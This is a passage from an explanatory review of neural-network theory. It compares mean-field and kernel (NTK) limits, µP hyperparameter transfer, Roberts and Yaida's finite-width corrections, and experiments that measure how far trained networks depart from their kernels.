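The squared error has a single-bowl shape as a function of the density $\rho$, though not as a function of the weights. Even so, Mei and colleagues explain, training may not reach the bottom of the bowl, because gradient descent can change the density only by moving neurons continuously. If the neurons form two separate groups, for instance, the share in each stays the same for as long as the groups stay apart, even if a different split would lower the error.

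Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions under which training gets to the bottom anyway:

- The loss is a convex function of the network's output, as the squared and logistic losses are, and training follows gradient flow exactly.
- The neurons are homogeneous. In one version of the theorem, multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by $r$ multiplies its contribution by $r^2$. In another, which covers sigmoid neurons, it is enough that the contribution is proportional to the output weight.
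- The initial cloud leaves no gaps. In the first version, every path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one must pass through the cloud, which holds, for example, if the neurons fill a sphere between the two.
- The cloud settles down to some limit as training continues.

Under these conditions, plus some technical smoothness assumptions, the limit has the lowest loss that any distribution of neurons can achieve. Finite networks get arbitrarily close to this loss if they are wide enough and train for long enough.

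The reason is easiest to see for $r^2$ neurons. If the loss is not yet at its minimum, $\Psi$ is negative in some direction, so adding neurons that point that way would reduce the loss. Because the cloud has no gaps, some neurons already point that way. Along a fixed direction, $\Psi$ is proportional to $r^2$, so its slope is proportional to $r$, and a neuron of size $r$ grows at a rate proportional to $r$. Even a tiny group of these neurons therefore grows exponentially until it noticeably reduces the loss, so the cloud can't have settled at a poor solution.

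The theorem gives no bound on the width or training time needed. Chizat and Bach call it qualitative, and they had to assume that the cloud converges because they could not prove it. A finite set of neurons always leaves gaps, so the third condition holds only in the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU neurons, because their gradient jumps at zero. Chizat and Bach cover them only after rewriting the weights in terms of signed squares. Above all, the theorem concerns only the value of the loss. If the loss is the error on a finite training set, many functions bring it to zero, and the theorem does not identify which one training finds.

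Their experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. When a network with 4 hidden neurons supplied the labels, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several artificial problems, training succeeded with slightly more neurons than the simplest solution needs. The obvious alternative is to spread fixed neurons over the whole space and train only their output weights, but the number of neurons this requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

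Mei and colleagues changed the training method so that they no longer had to assume that the cloud converges. If each step adds a little random noise and pulls the weights towards zero, the cloud always approaches a unique limit, whose loss is close to the minimum when the noise is small. The training time needed does not depend on the width, but it may grow exponentially with $D$. The theorem also requires a width that grows exponentially with the training time, so in the worst case it requires a network too large to build even for small $D$. The bounds are far better on favourable problems. For two classes that differ only in their overall spread, Mei and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough to get near the best possible error.

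### More than one hidden layer

The cloud picture requires neurons to be interchangeable parts of one average, and a deep network lacks this simple structure. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one weight for every neuron in the first, so its number of parameters grows with the width. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) handles this with a limit in which the output depends on paths of representative weights from the input to the output. Yang and Hu objected that the mean-field theories for deep networks did not cover the usual random initial weights. With such weights, dividing by $H$ in every layer makes the signal fade, so training cannot start.

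They looked for a better rule by asking how large each layer's weights and learning rate can be before something diverges, and arrived at the *maximal-update parameterization*, or µP. The table compares µP with the NTK parameterization for gradient descent on a fully connected network. The table folds all multipliers into the weights and gives each layer its own learning rate, which doesn't change the training. It omits constants that don't depend on the width.

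| Quantity | Kernel limit (NTK parameterization) | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, first layer | $1$ | $1$ |
| Initial weights, between hidden layers | $1/\sqrt H$ | $1/\sqrt H$ |
| Initial weights, output layer | $1/\sqrt H$ | $1/H$ |
| Learning rate, first layer | $1$ | $H$ |
| Learning rate, between hidden layers | $1/H$ | $1$ |
| Learning rate, output layer | $1/H$ | $1/H$ |
| Output before training | $1$ | $1/\sqrt H$ |
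| Change in a hidden neuron's response | $1/\sqrt H$ | $1$ |
| Change in the output | $1$ | $1$ |

The two rules initialize the hidden layers the same way, but µP makes the initial output weights smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and the learning rates of all the layers below larger by a factor of $H$.

In a network with hidden layers of width 10,000, the gradient for a weight between two hidden layers is about as large as an output weight, which is 0.01 in the kernel limit. With a learning rate of 1/10,000, the weight changes by one millionth. Each neuron sums over 10,000 such changes, which align with its inputs, so its response moves by 0.01. Under µP, the gradient is 1/10,000 and the learning rate is 1, so each weight changes by 1/10,000 and the neuron's response moves by 1.

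Raising the learning rate to get the same movement, while leaving the output weights at 0.01, would change the output by about 100, because the effects of the movements all have the same sign and 10,000 terms of size 0.01 add up. The change would grow with the square root of the width, reaching 10,000 with 100 million neurons. In the 10,000-neuron network, output weights of size 1/10,000 bring the change back to 1. Before training, these weights are unrelated to the hidden responses, so most of the terms cancel and the output is only about 0.01. This initial output shrinks to zero as the width grows, which is why every feature-learning limit in Yang and Hu's classification starts from a function that is zero everywhere.

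Shrinking the output weights alone would let the later layers learn but leave the first nearly fixed, because its gradient is about $1/H$ and each of its neurons sums just a few inputs. µP therefore raises the first layer's learning rate to order $H$. Yang and Hu proved that µP is the only stable rule in their family under which every layer contributes as much as it can. With one hidden layer, µP is the same as the mean-field limit of 2018.

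*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) gives a shorter derivation of µP. For hidden layers of equal width, its condition is that both the weight matrix and its change during training keep a spectral norm of order one. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The paper proves that µP is the only stable rule in the family that meets the condition throughout training, for almost every learning rate and large enough widths. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the earlier classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size and are standard for language models. Again, a limit either learns features or follows a fixed rule in which pretraining is useless, though this rule is no longer a linear kernel method.

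### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

µP has had more practical effect than anything else in infinite-width theory. Before training a network, developers must choose its *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. They usually do so by trying many values, which is unaffordable for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Under the usual parameterization, the best learning rate for a small network is wrong for a large one. Under µP, a step with a given learning rate changes every layer by about the same amount at any width, so developers can tune a narrow network and use its settings for a wide one.

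*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on transformers. A version of the language model BERT-large, which has about 350 million parameters, beat that model's published results using hyperparameters tuned on a model with 13 million. The whole search took as much compute as training BERT-large once. In a larger test, a model with 6.7 billion parameters used settings tuned on one with 40 million. It beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as its training. Comparisons with published results can't fully separate the effect of better tuning from other differences between the training runs. Later tests were broadly favourable. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that the best learning rate carried over in most of the transformer settings it tried, but not all.

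µP says nothing about depth, and large models are deeper as well as wider. For a network with a residual stream and $L$ layers, theorists proposed to multiply what each layer adds to the stream by $L^{-\alpha}$. The choice of $\alpha$ raises the question of lazy training again. Suppose all the layers push the result in a useful direction and the total change should be about 1. With 100 layers and $\alpha=1/2$, the multiplier is 1/10, so each layer may change its own output by only about 1/10. With $\alpha=1$ the multiplier is 1/100, and each layer can change by 1. As depth grows, layers under the rule with $\alpha=1/2$ come ever closer to their linear approximations.

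*Don't be lazy* (2025) compares these rules on language models and calls the one with $\alpha=1$ CompleteP. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better, and the computation saved relative to µP without a rule for depth.

| Rule | Loss, 32 layers | Saving | Loss, 179 layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 2.302 | – | 2.386 | – |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
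| CompleteP ($\alpha=1$) | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The gain is largest for the very deep and narrow model, which is still worse than the 32-layer one under every rule. On tests of reading and reasoning, the 32-layer model gained at most about two points from CompleteP, and on one test it did slightly worse. Setting $\alpha=1/2$ did worse than having no rule for depth at all, even though theorists had derived that value too, by studying networks whose depth goes to infinity. A mathematically sound limit can still be a poor guide to practice, and experiments had to decide between $\alpha=1/2$ and CompleteP.

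Simon and colleagues count hyperparameter transfer among the practical gains that theory has already delivered, but not everyone agrees that the theory was necessary. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that hyperparameters transfer under every parameterization they tested, including the standard one, if each layer's learning rate scales suitably with width. Their own rule for the standard parameterization did better than µP, and they reported that the assumptions of earlier theory would often have excluded the best scaling. The short derivation from spectral norms also suggests that infinite-width theory wasn't necessary, because it needs only estimates of size and someone could have found it without taking any limit.

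The rule did come out of the infinite-width analysis, though, and nobody had found it by trial and error in the preceding decades. The success of transfer confirms that Yang and Hu correctly worked out how the sizes of weights and updates depend on width. It is much weaker evidence for the limit's other predictions, such as which function a network learns, because transfer does not use them.

### What it takes to solve the equations

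In the kernel limit, linear algebra on one matrix of similarity scores gives the trained function. The mean-field limit requires following the neurons through training, which quickly becomes computationally demanding.

With one hidden layer, the density $\rho$ is defined on a space with as many dimensions as a neuron has parameters. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels that is 786 dimensions, and a grid with ten points along each would need $10^{786}$ points. Mei and colleagues could solve their examples numerically because the data had so much symmetry. In the simplest one, only the length of a neuron's weight vector mattered, which left one dimension. In the example with 60 relevant directions, four quantities described a neuron: its output weight, its constant, and the lengths of the parts of its weight vector inside and outside the relevant directions. Photographs and text have no such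 symmetry. One can still approximate the density with many sample points that each move according to the equation, but that amounts to training a wide network.

For deep networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, adapted *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method that physicists use for systems with many randomly coupled parts. It leaves out the weights altogether and describes each layer by its neurons' responses to the $P$ training inputs over time. The input $h$ that a typical neuron in layer $\ell$ receives for example $\mu$ at time $t$ is

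$$h^{\ell}_\mu(t)=u^{\ell}_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t ds\sum_{\alpha=1}^{P}\Big[A^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\Big]\,g^{\ell}_\alpha(s).$$

The term $u$, a Gaussian random function, is the signal that reaches the neuron through its random initial weights. The integral adds the effect of training. At each earlier time $s$, every training example $\alpha$ contributes in proportion to its remaining error $\Delta_\alpha(s)$, to the effect $g_\alpha(s)$ that this neuron has on the output for that example, and to the similarity $\Phi$ between the responses of the layer below to the two examples at the two times. The term $A$ accounts for signals travelling forwards and backwards through the same initial weights. The constant $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. Setting $\gamma_0=0$ removes the integral and recovers the kernel limit, while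 $\gamma_0=1$ gives the limit that Yang and Hu found by other means.

The equations are circular. The similarities $\Phi$ are averages over neurons,

$$\Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\big\langle\sigma(h^{\ell}_\mu(t))\,\sigma(h^{\ell}_\alpha(s))\big\rangle,$$

but one needs them to find out how the neurons behave. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from a guess for these averages, draw random histories of many neurons that are consistent with it, compute new averages from the histories, and repeat until the averages stop changing. The time this takes grows only as a power of the size of the problem. Computing Yang and Hu's version of the limit exactly takes a time that grows exponentially. The solutions agreed with trained networks at various widths, depths and strengths of feature learning, including strong feature learning, where the fixed kernel and small corrections to it went wrong. For convolutional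 networks on CIFAR-10, the experiments showed that the loss and the kernels develop in much the same way at different widths if $\gamma_0$ stays the same. That supports the scaling, though it did not involve solving the equations for the full dataset.

Solving them for the full dataset would be infeasible. $\Phi$ has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of times, so with $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, each layer's matrix is $PT\times PT$. For 100 examples and 100 steps, that is 100 million entries, which fits on a laptop. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, it is $2.5\times10^{15}$ entries, or about ten petabytes per layer at four bytes each. The kernel limit needs one 50,000 by 50,000 matrix, or about ten gigabytes. Training an actual wide network on these images takes far fewer computing resources than solving the equations that describe it. Like the kernel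 limit, the theory also assumes that data and training time stay fixed as the width grows.

The limit is simpler to solve for linear networks. In this case, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations become algebraic relations between matrices, which can be solved without random sampling. Yang and Hu noticed that an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer behaves exactly like a small one whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, if the small network's initial weights are set in a particular non-random way. A deep linear network can still learn features, but it can only compute a linear function of its input.

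More recent work has solved further cases, though they are similar to these. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025), by the two researchers behind the dynamical theory, solves the training of wide, deep linear networks on large amounts of random data. The solution reproduces hyperparameter transfer under µP and shows that the best learning rate shifts with width in the NTK parameterization. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of Word2Vec and derived formulas for the word vectors throughout training from the statistics of the text alone. The model learns its features one after another, and the formulas predict the order. A 2026 survey of the field by Simon and colleagues lists deep linear networks and *multi-index models*, where the target depends on only a few directions of the input, as solvable settings alongside kernel regression.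 Nobody has a formula comparable to $k(x_*,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}y$ for a deep nonlinear network that learns features from photographs or ordinary text.

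## The finite-width reply: start from the kernel and add corrections

Mean-field theory describes feature learning but has no general formula for the trained network. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) tried to describe feature learning and also get a formula. Their book, based on research with Boris Hanin, starts from the kernel limit and treats a real network as a small departure from it. Physicists often do this when a problem is too hard to solve but is close to one they can solve. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), Roberts dismisses the limit itself as a toy model of limited use, but he and Yaida think most practical networks are close enough to it for a correction to work.

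Random starting weights lead to a distribution over trained networks $f^*$, and Roberts and Yaida expand this distribution in powers of one over the width $H$:

$$p(f^*)=p^{\{0\}}(f^*)+\frac{p^{\{1\}}(f^*)}{H}+\frac{p^{\{2\}}(f^*)}{H^2}+\dots$$

The kernel limit is the first term in an expansion in powers of $1/H$, and the finite-width calculation keeps only that term and the next. In a Taylor series of the trained network around its starting weights, the kernel limit needs only the output and its first derivative. At order $1/H$ the second and third derivatives matter too, while all higher ones contribute at order $1/H^2$ or smaller. Because only the output and three derivatives need to be tracked, the training equations still have a closed-form solution. Unlike the kernel limit, this solution includes feature learning and depends on the details of the learning algorithm, as the results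 of real training do.

### How the kernel changes

The NTK is made of gradients, and the gradients change when the weights move. Under gradient flow, the kernel therefore obeys an equation much like the one for the output:

$$\frac{dK_t(x,x')}{dt}=-\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\big[D_t(x;x',x_\nu)+D_t(x';x,x_\nu)\big]\big(f(x_\nu)-y_\nu\big),$$

$$D_t(x;x',x'')=\nabla_\theta f(x')^\top\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x'').$$

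Roberts and Yaida call $D$ the *differential of the neural tangent kernel*. It determines how the remaining errors change the kernel, just as the kernel determines how those errors change the output.

In a network with one hidden layer, $D$ is a sum over the neurons in which the factor $1/\sqrt H$ appears three times. With 10,000 neurons, each term is about one millionth. The terms have random signs, because each contains an odd number of output weights, so their sum is only about 100 times a single term, or 1/10,000, which is $1/H$. $D$ also changes during training, through the third derivatives, and this changes the kernel further by an amount of the same order. The calculation accounts for the rate of nearly $1/H$ that Lee and colleagues had measured.

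The network of linear neurons from the previous section shows the correction at work. Give it the NTK scaling, $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_h a_hw_h\,x$, and one training example at $x=1$. Suppose the starting weights make the output 0 and the kernel exactly 2. The equations then have an exact solution for the kernel in terms of the output $f$ reached so far:

$$K=2\sqrt{1+\frac{f^2}{H}}=2+\frac{f^2}{H}-\frac{f^4}{4H^2}+\dots$$

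With 100 neurons and a label of 2, the kernel ends at 2.0396, and the first correction gives 2.04. With four neurons it ends at 2.83, and the first correction gives 3.

### Depth divided by width

Deep networks complicate this because each layer adds its own random deviations to those from the layer before. Roberts and Yaida found that the sizes of successive terms in the expansion depend on the ratio of depth to width, $r=L/H$, and that the effect of $D$ is proportional to $r$. Grosvenor and Jefferson constructed a quantum field theory for a general class of deep networks, in which they also expand in this ratio.

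A stack of random linear layers makes the build-up easy to calculate. Each layer multiplies the average squared signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/H$. After $L$ layers, the variance of the squared signal is $(1+2/H)^L-1$, measured relative to the square of its mean. The infinite-width answer is 0, and the first correction is $2L/H$. For 50 layers this gives:

| Width | Depth over width | First correction | Exact variance |
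|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.221 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | about 20 million |

At width 5,000 the first correction is almost exactly right. More generally, at a ratio of 0.01 the corrections are around one per cent, and the next terms, which the theory omits, should be around a hundredth of one per cent. At width 50 the first correction gives only a third of the true variance. At width 5 the networks differ so much between random starts that we can learn little about any one of them from an average.

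Roberts and Yaida describe the general case similarly, using the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is near zero, the network is not really deep. When it is small, their theory describes the network well, and when it is far above one, the network behaves chaotically. They estimate where the theory stops working and show that residual connections let networks be deeper before this happens.

The ratio also bears on Wentworth's 2021 question of whether ordinary networks should stop learning features as developers scale them up. One answer was that developers usually add layers as well as neurons, so the ratio need not approach zero.

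The book includes no experimental comparisons. Roberts and Yaida say they checked their formulas on their own computers and readers can easily do the same. Guillen, Misof and Gerken have since published some checks in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025). They adapted the diagrams that particle physicists use to organize long calculations, and wrote what they believe is the first program to compute the first-order corrections for several inputs at once. The results matched averages over many random networks at widths of about 20 and above. These tests cover kernels and related quantities before training, so they support the theory's starting point more than its account of what a network learns.

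### Lin's case for effective features

In October 2022, a day after the post on the coin problem appeared, Jennifer Lin recommended the book on the Alignment Forum and supplied an eight-page summary. She was impressed by its closed formula for the function that a finite network has learned by the end of training. The formula takes the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the training data and the learning algorithm, and is accurate enough to include feature learning. Lin read it as a regression in which the network learns suitable features from the data instead of a person designing them.

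A simplified model that Roberts and Yaida also use makes this reading concrete. Let $\Delta_j$ be the distance that parameter $j$ moves in training, and stop the Taylor series at second order:

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_j\phi_j(x)\,\Delta_j+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}\psi_{jk}(x)\,\Delta_j\Delta_k .$$

Here $\phi_j$ and $\psi_{jk}$ are the first and second derivatives of the output at the start. Without the last sum, this is linear regression on the fixed features $\phi_j$. With it, the derivative of the output with respect to parameter $j$ changes during training and ends up as

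$$\phi_j^{\text{eff}}(x)=\phi_j(x)+\sum_k\psi_{jk}(x)\,\Delta_k .$$

This is an *effective feature*. If $j$ is the output weight of a hidden neuron, the effective feature is that neuron's response to the input, adjusted for how training has changed the neuron's own weights. For a real network, the full formula also includes the third-derivative terms, which make it much more complicated.

Lin thought effective features might be better units for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Much of that research had examined individual neurons, which don't always correspond to meaningful properties of the data. She suggested searching for the inputs that most strongly activate an effective feature, as others had done for neurons. She also compared understanding a network to reverse-engineering a program. Most interpretability researchers try to read one program, whereas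 the book explains something about the language shared by all the programs that a given architecture and learning algorithm produce.

Lin also hoped the theory would help people forecast advanced AI. Some forecasts assume that the algorithms of 2020 would be enough if developers made the models larger. A theory that identifies which functions a given kind of network actually learns could test that assumption. Lin thought the book's results could already rule out one version of it, that plain fully connected networks would scale to artificial general intelligence, though she admitted this was close to a straw man.

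Lin acknowledged several difficulties. There are about as many effective features as weights. A network with 50 hidden layers of 5,000 neurons has 250,000 hidden neurons but more than 1.2 billion weights, so replacing neurons with effective features would leave about 5,000 times as many things to examine. Lin suggested starting with a very small model or finding a clever way to choose a subset. She was also unsure how the features relate to circuits, in which later parts of a network build on earlier ones, because the regression treats all the features alike. And the book worked out its theory mainly for fully connected networks, not for transformers, which seriously limits its use for forecasting the progress of language models.

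Neither gap appears to have closed. Guillen and colleagues made the corrections easier to derive, but they too consider only fully connected networks, and they do not reduce the number of effective features. The formula also takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Some quantities in the first correction depend on four inputs at once, so a full table of one such quantity for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would have about $6\times10^{18}$ entries, compared with $2.5\times10^9$ for the kernel.

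### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, argued in 2026 that the kernel limit is the wrong starting point for the expansion. The hidden layers learn nothing in this limit. Vaintrob calls it a trivial solution and thinks that adding corrections to it leaves most of the kernel's poor generalization in place. The expansion could instead start from the mean-field limit, in which the distribution of neurons has already adapted to the task.

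*Mean field sequence*, an introduction that Vaintrob wrote with Lauren Greenspan, says that the corrections help only where the kernel method already performs well. Even with them, the method still needs exponentially many examples on some tasks that gradient descent is known to learn, such as staircase functions. Another case is modular addition, arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In the regimes that people have studied, kernel methods only memorize the sums, whereas mean-field theory yields the trigonometric method that researchers have found inside trained networks.

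The linear example shows how an expansion around the kernel can fail. The mean-field version of that network divides the output by a further $\sqrt H$, so $f$ must grow to $2\sqrt H$ to reach a label of 2, which makes $f^2/H=4$ at every width. The exact kernel is then $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$, but the first five partial sums of the series are 2, 6, 2, 10 and −10. The series converges only while $f^2/H$ is at most 1, so widening the network doesn't help. Bordelon and Pehlevan had seen the same kind of failure in nonlinear networks. With the NTK scaling and a label of ordinary size, the series works very well, but the kernel hardly changes.

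Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, support the mean-field side of the comparison with a theorem. They consider Bayesian learning of functions of $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, with the depth held fixed. The probability that a network with random weights matches the target closely falls with width roughly as $e^{-Hs}$. They call $s$ the *reduced entropy*, and it measures how hard the target is, per neuron. They proved that three conditions are equivalent, up to some slack in the accuracy:

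- The reduced entropy grows no faster than some power of $d$.
- A network whose width grows no faster than some power of $d$ can compute the target.
- The infinitely wide mean-field learner can learn the target from a number of examples that grows no faster than some power of $d$.

Replacing each neuron with many slightly varied copies turns a small network into an infinite one. In the other direction, sampling a limited number of neurons from the infinite network gives a smaller network with nearly the same output on every input. A kernel learner has no such guarantee, as its failure on parities shows.

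### What the finite-width side can answer

The theorem compares the two limits and doesn't cover a kernel with corrections, so Vaintrob's claim about corrections rests on a more informal argument. The theorem also assumes a Bayesian learner, which can find parities that gradient descent struggles to learn. Parities therefore make the mean-field limit look better than trained networks are. Staircase functions are a fairer test, and the objection still holds for them.

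Vaintrob concedes much of this in *Generalization and infinite width*, his explanation of the paper. He writes that real models are not close to the infinite-width limit and that new phenomena appear at realistic widths. The bounds also grow exponentially with depth, so for deep networks they are only of theoretical interest. A network with 50 layers of 5,000 neurons is far outside the range where the theorem is useful. The expansion in the ratio of depth to width, however, was designed for such networks and for training by gradient descent.

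A mean-field starting point can also miss a good deal. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent with added noise. The model predicts when feature learning begins as the dataset grows or the noise falls, but substantially underestimates how much generalization then improves. The model leaves out the network's ability to select the relevant inputs. Theorists may therefore need corrections whichever limit they start from, and in principle they can also add terms in $1/H$ to the mean-field limit.

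The kernel expansion is therefore best defended for networks whose kernel changes only slightly during training, where it gives explicit finite-width answers that mean-field theory cannot yet match. *Mean field sequence* is compatible with this limited defence. It treats the recognition of handwritten digits as closer to the kernel picture and modular addition as closer to the mean-field one, and rejects the idea that a real network must belong wholly to either. But a correction that is reliable only while it is small is unlikely to explain how a network learns something that its starting kernel could not. How much this matters in practice depends on how far kernels change during ordinary training, which researchers can measure directly.

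## How closely trained networks follow their kernels

Soon after the kernel theory appeared, researchers trained real networks, solved the matching kernel regression on the same data and compared the two. Others computed the empirical NTK, the kernel of a finite network, several times during training to see how much it changed. The results depend on the network's design, the training settings and whether the weights started out random.

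### Accuracy on small photographs

The kernel record of 77 per cent on CIFAR-10 that interstice reported in 2019 came from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network and compared kernels with networks at five depths. To make the comparison fair, they trained the networks, which had 1,024 channels, without batch normalization, weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). The best kernel, with 11 layers, classified 77.4 per cent of the test images correctly. The network of the same depth reached 82.9 per cent, and the best network, with 6 layers, reached 83.8 per cent.

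These designs used pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer. Without pooling, the 3-layer kernel scored 64.5 per cent and its network 60.0, but with 21 layers the network scored 75.6 and the kernel 64.1. The extra layers improved the network by more than 15 points and left the kernel almost unchanged. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories confined to the kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

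In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) later raised the NTK's accuracy to 83.7 per cent by preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels and by using augmented data. They also list a kernel by Shankar and colleagues that reached 89.8 per cent. But no finite network corresponds to that kernel, and its designers tuned it on the test images, so it is poor evidence about how trained networks behave.

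Lee and colleagues' main experiment compared three designs, and the table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The networks use the NTK parameterization.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, small learning rate | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| 64 such networks, outputs averaged | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
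| NTK with preprocessing and augmented data | 61.5 | 70.5 | 83.7 |
| One network with augmented data and usual training methods | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

In the fully connected design, the kernel is 12 points more accurate than a single network. The kernel's prediction leaves out the random deviations from a single network's starting weights. Averaging 64 networks removes most of these deviations and brings the accuracy almost exactly level with the kernel's. With pooling, the averaged networks are 8 points more accurate than the kernel, so random deviations can't explain the difference.

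The last row adds weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero), a large learning rate and early stopping. The network then beats the improved kernel in all three designs, by 8, 15 and 3 points. Both weight decay and large learning rates can take even a wide network away from its kernel solution. The constant $\lambda$ in kernel regression corresponds to a pull towards the *starting* weights, so weight decay leads to a different solution. A learning rate above the threshold for linear behaviour can move the network from the sharply curved region where it began to a flatter one.

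Lee and colleagues also found that in convolutional networks without pooling, the infinite-width limit removes the benefit of applying the same detectors everywhere in an image. Because the detectors are shared, a layer's responses move with an object when it moves across the image, but at infinite width this has no effect on the network's output. When the researchers shifted the test images, a wide network of this kind lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrow convolutional network without pooling, trained with weight decay, lost much less accuracy.

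Comparing networks at a small learning rate can lead to the wrong design choice. In experiments on an artificial task, *Is deeper better?* (2020) found that a wide network's test error approached that of its NTK when the learning rate was small enough. At such rates, a network with seven hidden layers did better than one with a single hidden layer, but the shallower network did better when each used its best learning rate.

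### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the empirical NTK through ordinary training, mainly in a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at two times as

$$S=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathbf K_t\,\mathbf K_{t'})}{\lVert\mathbf K_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf K_{t'}\rVert},$$

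where $\lVert\mathbf K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices. The distance is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores overall growth.

They also trained a network normally for a while, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued training. This fixes the kernel at its current value. If the starting kernel were good enough, fixing it at the start would not hurt performance.

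Keeping the kernel fixed at its starting value gave much worse results than full training. The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and after three or four it performed about three times better than the starting kernel. It then kept changing at a steady rate. A kernel fixed once the network had completed between 15 and 45 per cent of its training did as well as full training.

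The first epochs also determined much of the outcome. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained each copy on different random batches. When they made the copies after two or three epochs, the finished networks lay in the same low-error region, and moving in a straight line between their weights did not raise the error. Copies made earlier could end up in separate regions.

In experiments reported in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that the kernel kept changing through most of training, and they disputed earlier suggestions that it settles after a few epochs. The steady movement that Fort and colleagues measured is compatible with this finding, because a kernel can become good enough for a task and still keep changing.

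*A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) found that the NTK of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 became more similar to the ideal kernel for the task during training. This ideal kernel, $K(x,x')=y(x)\,y(x')$, scores each pair of inputs by the product of their correct answers. The paper also found that, in 36 such networks, similarity scores computed from each layer's responses matched the task better in later layers than in earlier ones.

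But a good match on the training images did not guarantee good predictions. The last two layers of one network matched the task almost perfectly, but that network classified only 75.2 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 94.7 per cent for the best network.

Canatar and Pehlevan also saw a problem for expansions around the kernel limit, which predict small corrections to the similarity scores inside a network. In *neural collapse*, which others had found in networks trained for a long time, the scores in the last hidden layer become the products of the network's outputs, and small corrections to random features would be unlikely to produce that change.

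### What more data does

The gap between networks and their kernels would matter less if it stayed at a few percentage points as the training set grew. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error falls with the number of training examples, $P$. Test error often falls roughly as $P^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is called the scaling exponent. If $\beta$ were 0.3 for a network and 0.2 for its kernel, a hundred times more data would divide the network's error by 4.0 but the kernel's by only 2.5.

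In realistic settings, Vyas and colleagues found that finite networks had significantly larger data-scaling exponents than their infinite-width kernels or their empirical kernels at the start of training, meaning that the networks improved faster with more data. Even a kernel computed after the network had learned from a fixed number of examples improved more slowly than the network did. The kernel's features are fixed once it is computed, so additional data can't improve them as it can in a network that is still learning features.

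With very little data, the kernel can be more accurate than the network. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), Arora and several of the same colleagues compared convolutional kernels with a 34-layer residual network on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 images, the 14-layer kernel was right 36.6 per cent of the time and the network 33.2 per cent. The kernel still led by about one percentage point with 640 images, but with 1,280 the network could overtake it.

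The starting kernel is also still of some use for predicting which tasks are hard. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) measured how well various tasks matched the empirical NTK before training, and the match gave a good indication of which tasks were harder for real networks to learn. A kernel can apparently rank tasks correctly even if it overestimates how much data each needs.

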